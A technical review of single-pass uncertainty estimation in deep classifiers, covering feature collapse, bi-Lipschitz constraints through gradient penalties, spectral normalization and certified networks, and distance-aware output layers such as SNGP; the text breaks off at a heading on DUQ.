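# Distance-aware and informative representations for uncertainty estimation in deep networks

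## Uncertainty from a single network and the problem of feature collapse

Uncertainty estimation in deep learning means giving each of a neural network's predictions a numerical score that indicates how far to trust it. A classifier that labels medical scans or objects on a road will eventually receive an input unlike anything in its training data, and it will still return a label. A good uncertainty score rises on such an input, so that the system can hand the case to a person or fall back on another sensor. Some methods compute this score from a single network in a single pass. They work only if the network's features, the vector of activations it computes just before its output layer, still differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and ordinary training tends to erase that difference.

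### Two kinds of uncertainty and what they cost to estimate

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A handwritten digit halfway between a 3 and an 8 stays ambiguous however many digits the network trains on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) uses a working definition in which epistemic uncertainty is high at an input the model has not seen before and falls once that input joins the training set. The difference matters when choosing which images to pay experts to label, because the model learns little from a label for an inherently ambiguous image. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on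 the model and the features it receives.

The usual baselines are deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. A deep ensemble is a set of networks, commonly five, trained separately from different random initial weights. Their average output is the prediction, and their disagreement on an input indicates epistemic uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network several times on the same input, switching off a random subset of its units each time. The spread of the predictions is the uncertainty estimate.

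Gillis and Trappenberg describe ensembles as the de facto gold standard, but an ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation and storage of one. Dropout adds little computation in training but much more at prediction time. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, timed several methods on one V100 graphics processor, using a ResNet-50 network and small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. A plain softmax classifier took 0.36 milliseconds per image, while dropout with ten samples took 5.17 milliseconds, about fourteen times as long. SNGP, a single-pass method that puts a Gaussian process on top of the features, took 0.44 milliseconds. That difference can determine whether a method is usable in a car that has to react to each video frame. SNGP's speed advantage over dropout applies only to prediction. In training, SNGP took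 2.47 milliseconds per image, compared with 1.14 for the plain classifier.

Postels and colleagues group such techniques as deterministic uncertainty methods (DUMs), which estimate epistemic uncertainty in one forward pass through a single network with fixed weights. A DUM has no second prediction to compare with the first, so its uncertainty estimate must come from the network's output probabilities or its internal features.

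### Why output probabilities are not enough

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities $e^{f_k} / \sum_r e^{f_r}$. The largest probability, called the softmax confidence, requires no extra computation, but it can stay high or even rise as the input moves away from the training data.

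Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this overconfidence for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative values to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is affine (linear plus a constant) within each. As an input $x$ is scaled by a growing factor $\alpha$, $\alpha x$ eventually stays in one region, where the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, with $v_k$ and $a_k$ fixed. The gap between the top logit and each of the others therefore grows linearly with $\alpha$. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the confidence tends to 1. With two classes and a gap equal to $\alpha$, it is 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 10$. The result holds for almost every direction, provided that no two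 classes share the same $v_k$ in a region. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, slows the increase, but the confidence still tends to 1.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes how an extra output class can block this particular failure, because its probability comes to dominate those of the original classes far from the data. Hein and colleagues also point out that their theorem needs inputs that can grow without bound, whereas pixel values lie between 0 and 1. For images, the case against softmax confidence therefore rests on experiments.

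Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and then showed them pictures of clothing. The entropy of the softmax output, which is high when the probabilities spread over many classes, separated clear digits from ambiguous ones. On clothing, its values were arbitrary and overlapped with those for digits. In a smaller experiment, they trained five networks on the same data. All five gave high entropy at points that were familiar but ambiguous, but at unfamiliar points the entropy could be low for one network and high for another. Softmax entropy therefore measures aleatoric uncertainty reasonably well but is unreliable for epistemic uncertainty.

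Averaging several networks does not always give high uncertainty far from the training data. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) trained a deep ensemble on two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. The ensemble was uncertain along the boundary between the classes but certain almost everywhere else, including far from both crescents, because its members had all extrapolated in much the same way.

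The logits are a matrix $W$ times the feature vector $z$, so they depend only on the part of $z$ that lies in the span of the classifier's weight vectors. *CORE* (2026) notes that no score computed from logits alone can detect an unfamiliar image that produces confident logits, whatever the rest of $z$ looks like. This is a reason to examine the features as well as the output.

Hein and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result for radial basis function (RBF) classifiers, which compute their output from the distances between an input and stored training points. As those distances grow, the classifier's confidence approaches $1/K$ for each of $K$ classes, as one would want. But the theorem uses distances between raw inputs, and pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between images. Practical methods therefore measure distance or density in feature space, so they depend on what information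 the features preserve.

### Feature collapse

The 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues contains a toy problem that shows how features can lose information needed for an uncertainty score. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of $x_1$, flipped with a small probability. Suppose the network learns the feature $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. This feature is ideal for the task because $x_2$ carries no information about the label.

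The second coordinate of the point $(1, 1000)$ lies a thousand standard deviations from typical values, so by any ordinary standard the point is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Yet its feature is 1, the same as that of the typical point $(1, 0)$.

No output layer can fix this. The layer receives only the feature, so any uncertainty score it computes has the form $u(f(x))$. Since $f(1, 1000) = f(1, 0)$, both points get the same score, whether $u$ is a softmax, a distance to a class centre, a Gaussian process, a density model or any other function. Enlarging or retraining the output layer changes only $u$, so the two scores remain equal.

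van Amersfoort and colleagues named this effect feature collapse: the mapping of OOD inputs onto the features of familiar ones. A follow-up by several of the same researchers, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, pictures it in two dimensions. An unconstrained network that had to separate two clusters of points squeezed the whole plane onto a line. One marked point, which had nothing to do with either cluster, landed on top of the training data.

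In large networks the collapse is usually partial, and one can measure how much separation is left. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) took four networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier to distinguish the features of familiar images from those of OOD images. They trained this "oracle" on examples of both kinds, which real detectors don't have. On the harder datasets it still failed to separate them cleanly, and Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. That is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might do better, but a detector trained without OOD examples is unlikely to. In a smaller experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and a standard distance score distinguished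 dogs from familiar images barely better than chance.

Neural collapse, a pattern found late in the training of deep classifiers, partly explains why training produces feature collapse so readily. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, and these points spread out symmetrically. The usual classification loss rewards a network for discarding everything about an input except its class, and *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites theory under which this arrangement minimizes that loss, along with evidence that it makes OOD inputs harder to separate.

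A network is sometimes right to discard information. A reading of 1000 for $x_2$ should raise an alarm if $x_2$ is a patient's blood value, but the network should ignore it if $x_2$ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, an example from van Amersfoort and colleagues. We cannot tell from the training data which case applies. Forcing a network to stay sensitive to its input therefore requires an assumption about which differences matter, and may reduce accuracy.

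### Two remedies

Distance awareness ties distances between features to distances between inputs. Training or the network's design enforces this by setting lower and upper bounds on the ratio of feature distance to input distance (a bi-Lipschitz constraint). With a lower bound of one tenth, the features of $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1000)$ must be at least 100 apart, which rules out $f(x) = x_1$. The constraint requires choosing a distance in the input space, and no choice is obviously right for images.

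The other approach is to make the representation informative, so that the features retain more about the input than the prediction task requires. For instance, a second network can be trained to reconstruct the input from the features. If the features contain only $x_1$, the second network minimizes its error on $x_2$ by always predicting 0, which gives an average squared error of 1. That error can fall only if the features also encode $x_2$. This approach does not require choosing a distance between inputs, but it does not determine where in feature space the extra information ends up.

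### A map of the methods

A DUM must both prevent feature collapse and turn features into an uncertainty score, and Postels and colleagues classify DUMs by how they do each. They divide the scoring methods into discriminative ones, which derive uncertainty from the prediction itself, and generative ones, which fit a probability model to the features and treat low likelihood as high uncertainty. The discriminative methods use either the distance to a class centroid (a typical feature vector for the class) or a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from its training points. The generative methods use either a Gaussian mixture, with one bell-shaped distribution per class, or a normalizing flow, an invertible network that can represent more complicated densities.

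| How the features are regularized | Class centroids (discriminative) | Gaussian process (discriminative) | Gaussian mixture (generative) | Normalizing flow (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance awareness | DCS, DUQ | SNGP, DUE | DDU | none |
| Informative representations | none | none | DCU, MIR | invertible networks, PostNet |

Van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed DUQ in 2020 and DUE in 2021, and Mukhoti and colleagues proposed DDU. DCS is an older confidence score based on distances. MIR adds a reconstruction task, DCU trains the network to tell individual images apart, and PostNet learns its density model together with the classifier. The classification dates from 2022, but methods from it are still in use. For example, *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes DUQ and DDU.

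The gaps in the table have different causes. Centroid and Gaussian-process methods typically rely on RBF kernels, which assume that distances between features are meaningful, so Postels and colleagues rule out using those kernels with features that are only informative. A flow could be used on distance-aware features without a comparable problem. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that a flow might estimate the density better, but chose Gaussians for being simple and working well enough. The two rows can also overlap, since some invertible residual networks are both distance-aware and informative.

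### Two tests of an uncertainty score

Researchers evaluate these scores with two tests, both of which use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, researchers can use it to compare a distance with a log-likelihood or an entropy.

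In OOD detection, the positive cases are inputs from another dataset and the negative cases are new inputs from the dataset the network was trained on. In error ranking, the positive cases are the network's wrong predictions and the negative cases are its correct ones, often on test images that experimenters have progressively blurred or corrupted. Postels and colleagues call the ability to rank errors "calibration", though the word more often means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Most DUMs cannot be calibrated in that sense because their scores are not probabilities.

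A score can detect OOD inputs perfectly and still fail to rank errors. Suppose that one label in ten is flipped in the toy problem, both for familiar points and for points with an enormous $x_2$. The network predicts the sign of $x_1$, so it is wrong on a tenth of each group. A score equal to the size of $x_2$ separates the groups perfectly, which gives an OOD AUROC of 1. But wrong and correct predictions have the same distribution of $x_2$, so the score's AUROC for error ranking is 0.5. Unlike ranking errors, detecting unfamiliar inputs requires no knowledge of what the classifier predicts. In practice, Postels and colleagues found that several DUMs that were competitive at OOD detection ranked errors worse than plain softmax entropy.

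The reverse failure is just as easy to construct. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs makes all its mistakes on animals that look like a bit of both. Its softmax entropy is high on exactly those images, so it ranks the errors well. Li and colleagues point out that the same classifier may label an airplane a cat with high confidence if the airplane shares the features that distinguish cats from dogs. An error-ranking test with only cats and dogs would never reveal this mistake.

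## Keeping distances: gradient penalties and spectral normalization

### The bi-Lipschitz condition

A network $f$ is bi-Lipschitz if there are two constants $0 < c_1 \le c_2$ such that, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$c_1\, d(x,x') \;\le\; \|f(x)-f(x')\| \;\le\; c_2\, d(x,x').$$

Here $d$ is the chosen distance between inputs, usually Euclidean, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean length of a vector. The collapsed feature $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ from the toy problem fails the condition, since $c_1$ would have to be 0. The map $(x_1,\, x_2/10)$ satisfies it with $c_1=0.1$ and $c_2=1$.

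The lower bound prevents collapse because an input at least $D$ away from every training input has a feature at least $c_1 D$ away from every training feature. The upper bound makes $f$ smooth, so a slightly different photograph of a familiar object gets a similar feature. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) connects this smoothness with better generalization and with robustness to adversarial attacks, which are small input changes chosen to mislead a network.

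An uncertainty score based on distance needs both bounds. Suppose a familiar test image lies within $r$ of some training image, while an unfamiliar one lies at least $D$ from all of them. In feature space, the familiar image is at most $c_2 r$ from some training feature, and the unfamiliar one is at least $c_1 D$ from all of them. These bounds guarantee that the unfamiliar image is farther from the training features only if $D/r$ exceeds $c_2/c_1$, which Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024) call the distortion in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*. Multiplying all features by 10 raises both constants tenfold but doesn't change the distortion, so a large $c_1$ means little by itself.

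### Penalizing the gradient

DUQ, the centroid method from 2020, encourages the condition through an extra term in the training loss. In general form, a two-sided gradient penalty is

$$\lambda\,\big(\|\nabla_x s(x)\| - t\big)^2,$$

where $s(x)$ is a single number computed from the network's output, $\nabla_x s(x)$ is the vector of its sensitivities to each input coordinate, $t$ is a fixed target and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term grows when the gradient is too long, which means that the network overreacts to small changes, and also when it is too short, which means that the network is ignoring its input. It works with any architecture. The benchmark in *probly* uses $\lambda = 0.5$ for DUQ.

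The penalty makes training slower because it adds a derivative with respect to the input to the loss. Training must then differentiate that derivative with respect to the weights, which takes an additional backward pass through the network. In their 2021 work on DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues also report that training stability and the penalty's effect depend on the choice of $\lambda$.

A more basic problem is that controlling the length of the gradient does not prevent the network from contracting distances in some directions. If $x$ moves in a direction $v$ of length 1, then $s$ changes at the rate $\nabla_x s(x)\cdot v$. This rate equals the gradient's length only in the steepest direction, and it is zero in every direction perpendicular to the gradient, however long the gradient is. For example, the collapsed feature $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ has gradient $(1,0)$ everywhere, so with a target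 of 1 the penalty is zero, although the feature ignores $x_2$.

Ruling out local collapse would require a lower bound, at every possible input, on the smallest singular value of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every feature with respect to every input coordinate. Training applies the penalty only at the examples it uses, so the network may not be bi-Lipschitz when training ends, as Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024) point out in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*. A gradient penalty may still help in practice, but it only encourages the network to preserve distances and does not guarantee any bi-Lipschitz constants.

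### Spectral normalization and residual blocks

Spectral normalization constrains the weights directly. The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ of a weight matrix $W$ is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch any vector. Whenever the norm exceeds a chosen limit $\gamma$, the training procedure replaces $W$ with $\gamma W/\|W\|_2$.

Finding all the singular values of a large matrix after every weight update would be slow, so implementations estimate the largest one by power iteration. They start with a random vector $v$ of length 1, multiply it by $W$ and then by the transpose of $W$, and rescale the result to length 1. Each round strengthens the part of $v$ that lies in the most-stretched direction, so $\|Wv\|$ approaches the spectral norm. For example, if $W$ multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, and $v$ starts with equal coordinates,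 the estimate is 2.24 at first, 2.98 after one round and 2.9998 after two. Weights change only slightly between updates, so an implementation can keep $v$ and run very few rounds each time (one in the SNGP implementation in *probly*). The estimate can be below the true norm but never above it, so a rescaled matrix can end up slightly above its limit.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance. ReLU units never increase a distance, so the Lipschitz constant of a stack of layers with ReLUs between them is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. This is only an upper bound and doesn't prevent distances from shrinking, since a matrix of zeros satisfies any limit on the spectral norm and maps all inputs to the same point.

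The lower bound comes from residual connections. A residual block computes $F(x) = x + g(x)$, where $g$ is a small stack of layers. Let $g$ have a Lipschitz constant of at most $c < 1$. For two inputs,

$$F(x)-F(x') = (x-x') + \big(g(x)-g(x')\big).$$

The second difference is at most $c\,\|x-x'\|$ long. If it points the same way as the first, it lengthens the total by at most that amount, and if it points the opposite way, it shortens the total by at most that amount. Hence

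$$(1-c)\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|F(x)-F(x')\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The change made by $g$ is too small to cancel the difference between two inputs. The lower bound cannot be improved, since $g(x)=-cx$ gives $F(x)=(1-c)x$. In a network that applies $L$ such blocks in sequence, the factors multiply, so the whole network has lower and upper constants $(1-c)^L$ and $(1+c)^L$.

These constants can differ greatly. With $L=4$ and $c=0.9$ they are 0.0001 and 13.0, a distortion of about 130,000. With $L=3$ and $c=0.1$ they are 0.729 and 1.331, a distortion of 1.8. In the four-block network, an unfamiliar input would have to lie 130,000 times as far from the training data as an ordinary test input before the bounds guaranteed that its feature was farther away, which makes the guarantee useless for this network. However, this is a worst case, which a trained network reaches only if all four blocks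 shrink the same difference as much as the constraint allows.

A small $c$ gives better constants but makes the network less capable, because every block approaches the identity map as $c$ approaches 0. The usual SNGP network for images has twelve residual blocks, and keeping their combined distortion below 10 would require a $c$ below about 0.096. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi note that the network cannot represent some functions, including $y=-x$, for any $c$ below 1. Nemani and colleagues regard the need to tune $c$ as a possible obstacle to using the method.

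### Where the guarantee fails

In practice the limit is usually well above 1. The *probly* benchmark sets it to 6.0 for SNGP. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives 3 to 6 as the typical range in earlier work, where limits above 1 had produced better results. With $c=6$ the lower constant $1-c$ is $-5$, so the lower bound places no restriction on the network. The block could learn $g(x)=-x$ and output zero for every input. The limit also applies to each layer separately, so two layers inside $g$ could together stretch a distance by a factor of 36.

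Batch normalization, a standard component of image networks, weakens the constraint further. It multiplies each channel (one of the feature maps computed in parallel) by a learned scale divided by the channel's standard deviation. A channel with scale 1 and standard deviation 0.1 is multiplied by 10. SNGP normalizes the convolutions but does not limit these factors. van Amersfoort and colleagues found that the factors reach about 12 in trained residual networks and that 95% of them exceed 1. A convolution limited to 0.9 and followed by batch normalization can therefore stretch a difference more than tenfold. DUE extends the normalization to the batch normalization layers, which restores an upper bound for the whole network. It restores a lower bound only if the Lipschitz constant of each $g$ also stays below 1.

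Power iteration computes the spectral norm exactly for fully connected layers and 1×1 convolutions. For convolutions with larger kernels, DUE uses an estimate that can be lower than the true norm, so a layer can exceed its limit undetected.

There is also an error in the other direction, as the product of the layers' norms often overstates how much the network stretches distances. This happens because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi fitted the line $y=50x$ with networks whose overall Lipschitz constant they capped. A network that could reach its cap would fit the line with a cap of 50, but the spectrally normalized one needed a cap of about 100. A strict cap therefore reduces flexibility more than its value suggests.

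Better engineering could in principle fix all of these problems, but it can't fix the one caused by reducing the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of $32\times 32\times 3 = 3072$ numbers, and the network in DUE turns it into 640 features. Smith and colleagues proved that no function from $n$ dimensions into fewer than $n$ is bi-Lipschitz. The upper bound would make such a function continuous, and the lower bound would make it one-to-one by giving different inputs different features. But a theorem of Brouwer's rules out any continuous one-to-one map from the whole of an $n$-dimensional space into a space of fewer dimensions.

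The reason is easy to see for a linear map. A matrix with 640 rows and 3072 columns sends at least 2432 independent directions to zero, so moving the input along any of them leaves the features unchanged. A smooth nonlinear network behaves like its Jacobian near each point, so it has at least that many directions in which a step of length $\epsilon$ changes the features by only about $\epsilon^2$. Taking $1/\epsilon$ such steps, recomputing the directions after each one, moves the input a distance of about 1 if the steps do not double back. The total change in the features is about $\epsilon^2/\epsilon = \epsilon$, which smaller steps can make arbitrarily small. Smith and colleagues offer this as intuition for the theorem, and it also gave them a practical way to search for collapsed images.

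The theorem applies to the whole input space, and photographs fill only a small part of it. Projecting the plane onto its first coordinate merges many points, but no two points on the line $x_2 = 2x_1$. A network could likewise keep all natural images apart while collapsing other parts of pixel space. So the theorem rules out a guarantee for all inputs, but it does not show that familiar and unfamiliar photographs collapse together. This is less reassuring for corrupted or artificial images, which may lie well away from the set of natural ones.

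The objection may not apply to problems with few input variables. Nemani and colleagues trained residual networks with 64 units per layer on a regression problem with two input variables. The spectrally normalized network with a Gaussian process output layer gave high uncertainty to 200 points far from the training data, while a comparable network without the normalization gave them low uncertainty.

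### What may survive downsampling

Image networks lose most of their dimensions by downsampling, and Smith and colleagues asked which differences between images remain after it. A convolution with stride 2 is equivalent to a stride-1 convolution followed by discarding every second pixel along each axis, so the loss happens in a fixed operation whose effects are well understood.

An image can be written as a sum of waves, where low frequencies carry its broad shapes and high frequencies its fine texture. Discarding pixels destroys information about the fine texture. For example, dropping every second pixel turns the row $1, -1, 1, -1$ into $1, 1$, which is also what the constant row $1, 1, 1, 1$ becomes. Waves below half the original maximum frequency survive if a filter first removes the higher frequencies, which would otherwise appear as lower ones. After two layers that each drop every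 second pixel along each axis, the network can represent only the lowest quarter of the original frequency range along each axis.

It remains to show that the residual blocks preserve low-frequency differences before the downsampling reaches them. Convolutions strengthen or weaken each frequency separately, and batch normalization rescales whole channels, but the ReLU is harder to handle because it mixes frequencies. It multiplies the difference between two feature maps, pixel by pixel, by factors between 0 and 1, which smears it across neighbouring frequencies. Suppose that the low band holds more of the difference than any other band of equal width. After the smearing, it holds a weighted average of what such bands held before, so its share cannot grow.

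If $g$ is a contraction overall and this assumption holds, $g$ also shortens the low-frequency part of the difference. The argument for residual blocks then applies to that part alone: $x + g(x)$ preserves at least a fixed positive fraction of it, and downsampling leaves it intact. (An appendix to the paper gives the lower constant for a residual block as $1/(1+c)$. The example $g(x)=-cx$ rules this out, and the correct value is $1-c$.)

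The proof assumes that low frequencies dominate the difference in the original images and at every layer. Smith and colleagues tested this on small residual networks trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, with 25 random seeds for each setting. Low frequencies dominated in 86% of cases at the input, but in only 18% to 54% at the intermediate layers. The conclusion held far more often than this assumption. With limits below 1, $g$ shortened the low-frequency difference in every case tested. With a limit of 6, it did so in 95% of cases in the first block, 92% in the second, and all cases in the third and fourth.

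Networks without spectral normalization did almost as well, with 86% in the second block and 100% in the other three. The frequency argument plausibly explains how residual networks carry coarse differences through downsampling, but these results provide little evidence that spectral normalization is responsible. The test is also easy to pass because it checks only that $g$ shortens the difference, so a block in which $g$ nearly cancelled the input would pass.

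Smith and colleagues then searched for collapse. Their algorithm starts from a real image and takes random steps, after removing from each step the component that would change the distance to the original features. In a standard network, it found images that were far from the starting point but had nearly the same features, even when it could change only low frequencies, so the assumption about the intermediate layers must fail for some inputs. When the researchers enforced the assumption by putting a low-pass filter after every residual block, the low-frequency search failed, but searches that could change high frequencies still succeeded. The filters also reduced accuracy considerably.

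Even where the argument applies, it covers only unfamiliar inputs that differ from familiar ones in broad shape. An input that differs only in fine texture could still collapse onto the features of a familiar one.

### Networks with certified bounds

Two designs from 2024 build the bi-Lipschitz condition into the network, so that it holds with chosen values of $c_1$ and $c_2$ for any setting of the trainable parameters. Both apply to maps that have as many outputs as inputs. The dimension argument still applies, so a network for $224\times 224$ colour images would need 150,528 features to keep the guarantee end to end.

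BiLipNet, by Wang and colleagues, uses residual layers of the form $F(x)=\mu x + H(x)$, where $H$ contains several layers. A condition on all the weight matrices of $H$ taken together ensures that

$$\big(F(x)-F(x')\big)\cdot(x-x') \;\ge\; \mu\,\|x-x'\|^2.$$

The left side is at most $\|F(x)-F(x')\|$ times $\|x-x'\|$, so dividing by $\|x-x'\|$ shows that $F$ stretches distances by a factor of at least $\mu$. The same condition also gives an upper bound, which applies to the layers jointly and so avoids the looseness of multiplying their separate norms. Such a layer cannot turn the difference between two inputs by more than 90 degrees, so BiLipNet alternates these layers with orthogonal ones, which rotate or reflect vectors and preserve all distances. The network has about 1.5 times as many parameters as a spectrally normalized one of the same depth and width.

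Kinoshita and Toyoizumi control the whole network with two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Their network first builds a convex function $G$, one that curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, and then computes

$$f(x) = \arg\max_y \Big\{ y\cdot x - G(y) - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\|y\|^2 \Big\} + \alpha x.$$

The quadratic term prevents the maximizing $y$ from moving more than $\beta$ times as far as $x$ does. Convexity prevents $y$ from moving backwards relative to $x$, so adding $\alpha x$ makes the output move at least $\alpha$ times as far as $x$. The constants are therefore $c_1=\alpha$ and $c_2=\alpha+\beta$. If $G=0$, the maximum is at $y=\beta x$ and the network reaches its upper bound. If $G$ curves sharply, $y$ hardly moves and the output is close to $\alpha x$ plus a constant.

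Each input requires solving an optimization problem, and each step of the solution takes roughly ten times as much computation as a pass through an ordinary network. A single unit of this type can also represent only gradients of convex functions, which excludes even a 90-degree rotation of the plane.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi compared how closely each design can approach its slope limit by fitting a function with a jump, where the ideal slope is as steep as the limit permits. With a limit of 5, the spectrally normalized network reached 80% of the permitted slope, BiLipNet 98% and their own network 100%. With a limit of 50, the figures were 33%, 7% and 99.9%. Wang and colleagues, however, fitted a step function with constants of 0.1 and 10 and found BiLipNet much tighter than spectral normalization. BiLipNet's advantage seems to depend on the limit, perhaps because its bounds still multiply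 across many layers.

Wang and colleagues compared BiLipNet with spectral normalization for uncertainty estimation, using the same Gaussian-process output layer and the same certified constants. They used three layers and $c=0.1$, which give the constants 0.729 and 1.331 from the example above. On the two interlocking crescents, the spectrally normalized network did not fully separate the training data from the unfamiliar points, while BiLipNet did. A network can therefore preserve distances closely and still give poor uncertainty estimates if its features are too rigid to adapt to the data.

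For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, batch normalization was removed and each group of four residual layers was certified. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on uncorrupted test images. ECE is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

| $c$ | Distortion per group | CIFAR-10: spectral normalization | CIFAR-10: BiLipNet | CIFAR-100: spectral normalization | CIFAR-100: BiLipNet |
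|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.3 million | 76.7%, ECE 0.057 | 86.2%, ECE 0.020 | 36.9%, ECE 0.131 | 51.0%, ECE 0.230 |
| 0.65 | 494 | 72.5%, ECE 0.058 | 86.7%, ECE 0.015 | 33.0%, ECE 0.117 | 55.2%, ECE 0.225 |
| 0.35 | 18.6 | 62.7%, ECE 0.069 | 84.5%, ECE 0.010 | 26.5%, ECE 0.101 | 54.4%, ECE 0.194 |

BiLipNet is far more accurate at every setting. It is more accurate with a distortion of 18.6 than the spectrally normalized network is with a distortion of 2.3 million. Its calibration error is lower on CIFAR-10 but nearly twice as high on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 error "slightly" higher, which understates the difference. Calibration on familiar classes is also weak evidence of whether a network can recognize unfamiliar images.

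The certificate also lowers accuracy considerably. DUE, which uses spectral normalization without a valid lower bound, reaches about 95.6% on CIFAR-10, nine points more than the certified network. The comparison is rough because the training setups differ, but the gap helps explain why practitioners choose limits above 1.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi tested the detection of unfamiliar images, comparing their network with DUQ's gradient penalty but not with spectral normalization. On the two crescents, their network with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=4$ was confident in a tighter region around the training data than DUQ was. They then trained classifiers on FashionMNIST and averaged the results over five runs. Replacing the gradient penalty with their network raised the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits from 0.862 to 0.896. For notMNIST, a dataset of letters in unusual typefaces, the AUROC rose from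 0.900 to 0.964. Accuracy rose by one percentage point.

These image results, however, used $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=3$. With $\alpha=0$ the certified lower bound is zero, so the design did not rule out feature collapse. The improvement may have come from the upper bound, the different architecture or easier training, but it cannot have come from a guaranteed minimum distance between features.

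## Turning distance into uncertainty: class centroids and Gaussian-process output layers

Features that preserve distances do not by themselves give a useful uncertainty score, because an ordinary output layer does not measure how far a feature lies from the training data. Suppose a network's feature vector $h$ is its two inputs, so that it preserves every distance exactly. The training data form two clusters around $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and a linear output layer computes the logits $-2h_1$ and $2h_1$. The softmax confidence is 0.98 at the centre of the right-hand cluster. At $(100,0)$, far from both clusters, it is 1 to more than a hundred decimal places. The confidence increases with distance from the boundary between the classes, regardless of the distance to the data.

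DUQ, SNGP and DUE each replace this layer with one that responds to distance.

### The minimax argument

In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced SNGP and gave a decision-theoretic argument for it. They divide all possible inputs into an in-domain region, which the training data come from, and everything else. A network can learn how labels depend on inputs inside the region, but the training data carry no information about the labels outside it.

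They judge predictions by a strictly proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is smallest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The log loss, $-\log p$ for the probability $p$ given to the true class, is one example. Expected calibration error is not strictly proper, since a model that ignores its input and always predicts the overall class frequencies also has zero calibration error.

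The model must then minimize its expected loss in the worst case, where an adversary picks the labels of all inputs outside the region. Suppose there are ten classes and the model gives 0.91 to one of them and 0.01 to each of the others. The adversary picks one of the others, at a cost of $-\log 0.01 = 4.6$. A uniform prediction costs $\log 10 = 2.3$ whatever the adversary does. No other prediction has a worst case this low, because it must give some class less than 0.1. The best overall prediction is therefore

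$$p(y\mid x) = p_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{in}\mid x) + \tfrac{1}{K}\,\big(1-P(\text{in}\mid x)\big),$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is what the model has learned and $P(\text{in}\mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ is in-domain. If the model gives a class 0.95 but the input has only a 0.2 chance of being in-domain, the formula lowers that probability to 0.27.

The adversary is a strong assumption. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, an extended version of the work, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the result also treats all classes as equally unrelated. A pickup truck may be unfamiliar to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, but "truck" is still a better guess than "frog", so a uniform prediction would be too cautious.

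The formula also takes $P(\text{in}\mid x)$ as known. Liu and colleagues call distance awareness a necessary condition for good uncertainty estimates, but their proof shows only that the best prediction depends on this probability. A model could estimate it in other ways, for example from a density. The argument is a good reason to measure how familiar an input is, and distance is one possible measure.

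Their formal definition also has a problem, because it requires uncertainty to rise with the average distance from $x$ to the training data (average squared distance in the 2020 version). Suppose half the training points are at $-10$ and half at $10$. The average squared distance is 100 at the empty midpoint and 200 at either cluster, so the midpoint would have to receive the lower uncertainty. A Gaussian process sensibly gives the midpoint higher uncertainty, because its uncertainty depends mostly on nearby training points. It therefore does not satisfy the definition that Liu and colleagues use it to illustrate.

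### DUQ: distance to a class centroid

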